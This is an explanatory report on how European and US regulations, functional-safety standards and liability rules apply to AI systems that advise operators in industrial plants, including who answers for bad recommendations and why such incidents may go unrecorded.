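The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires independent assessment of safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk rules and told the European Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws, but the requirements themselves remain. Machine builders may have to follow the Machinery Regulation for up to 18 months before the Commission's rules apply.

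### Safety standards and AI

The published edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, dates from 2010. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog by the chipmaker Analog Devices, says that edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1. That summary is probably too broad, because the entry in the standard concerns AI used for correcting faults.

The vote on the first part of the third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), was due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI and includes more detailed requirements for staff competence and for the independence of people who check safety work.

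BSI, Britain's standards body, circulated a draft under the same title that sorts algorithms into classes. The standard applies directly to class I algorithms, while developers of class II algorithms must also meet ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft's scope has no such provision for class III, though the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs those algorithms. A language model is unlikely to qualify for class I, since nobody can specify all its behaviour in advance. The final wording may differ from the draft.

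That companion specification was unfinished in 2026. In May, DIN, Germany's standards body, still listed the part with the requirements as a project, and ISO/IEC had closed comments on the part with examples on 11 April. The published document is a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which describes methods and risks. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and ordinary safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. Decision support is closest to the last case, because the trip protects the plant from a mistake that began with the AI.

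In June 2026, the IEC reissued all parts of IEC 61511, its functional safety standard for process plants. The standard refers developers of new safety devices to IEC 61508, so a supplier building a model into a trip would have to meet the requirements above. An AI that only advises stays outside the safety instrumented system.

The boundary is less clear if a plant claims SIL 1 for an operator's response to an alarm. According to BSI's draft, a person can be part of a safety-related system. If the operator can't respond in time without the AI, the AI is arguably part of that system and would have to meet the standard. The plant can avoid this problem by showing that operators respond in time without the AI.

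### Who answers for a bad recommendation

In the United States, OSHA has issued no rules specifically on AI in safety programmes, but employers must still follow its existing regulations and keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, according to National Law Review. That duty "cannot be handed off to a vendor or an algorithm". An employer who installed an AI to prevent a violation would still be liable if the violation occurred.

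A supplier may also be liable. A new EU product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence. It excludes damage to property used only for business, so a company with a ruined furnace would have to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier.

A plant can also take on a supplier's duties under the AI Act, for example by turning an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original supplier must then provide documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A plant that builds an emergency adviser on a general language model should check whether the model's terms rule out such use. If they do, the plant could have the legal duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

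Instead of blaming the operator on shift, the company should name a manager who signs the approval, receives the drift and near-miss reports, and has authority to switch the AI off. Blaming the operator would usually be unfair, because an operator with 86 seconds to judge advice did not choose the model, set its error limit or decide how much time to allow for the check. It would also make the plant less safe, because operators who could be personally blamed for approving advice have a reason to hide mistakes that the near-miss review depends on. Operators remain responsible for following procedures and reporting what they saw.

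### Accidents that may go unrecorded

The cases described earlier in which AI advice made an emergency worse, such as the leaking reflux drum, took place in simulators. They don't show how often the same thing happens in real plants, and accident records may not show it either.

When an operator follows bad advice from the system, the visible cause is the operator's action, so the incident report may list it as human error. If the safety trip works, staff may record only an unplanned shutdown. When the system fails to give advice it should have given, there is even less evidence to find. The company and its supplier may also prefer to settle the matter privately, and CISA's scheme for sharing information about AI security incidents is voluntary.

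The law will fill only part of this gap. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the Commission must include a matching duty in its machinery rules, but many advisory systems will fall outside both. OSHA's process safety standard requires plants to investigate incidents that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, whatever the cause. However, an investigator who never asks about the AI may not learn that it played a part. Companies could easily correct this by asking on their incident forms what the AI was showing at the time and whether the operator acted on it.
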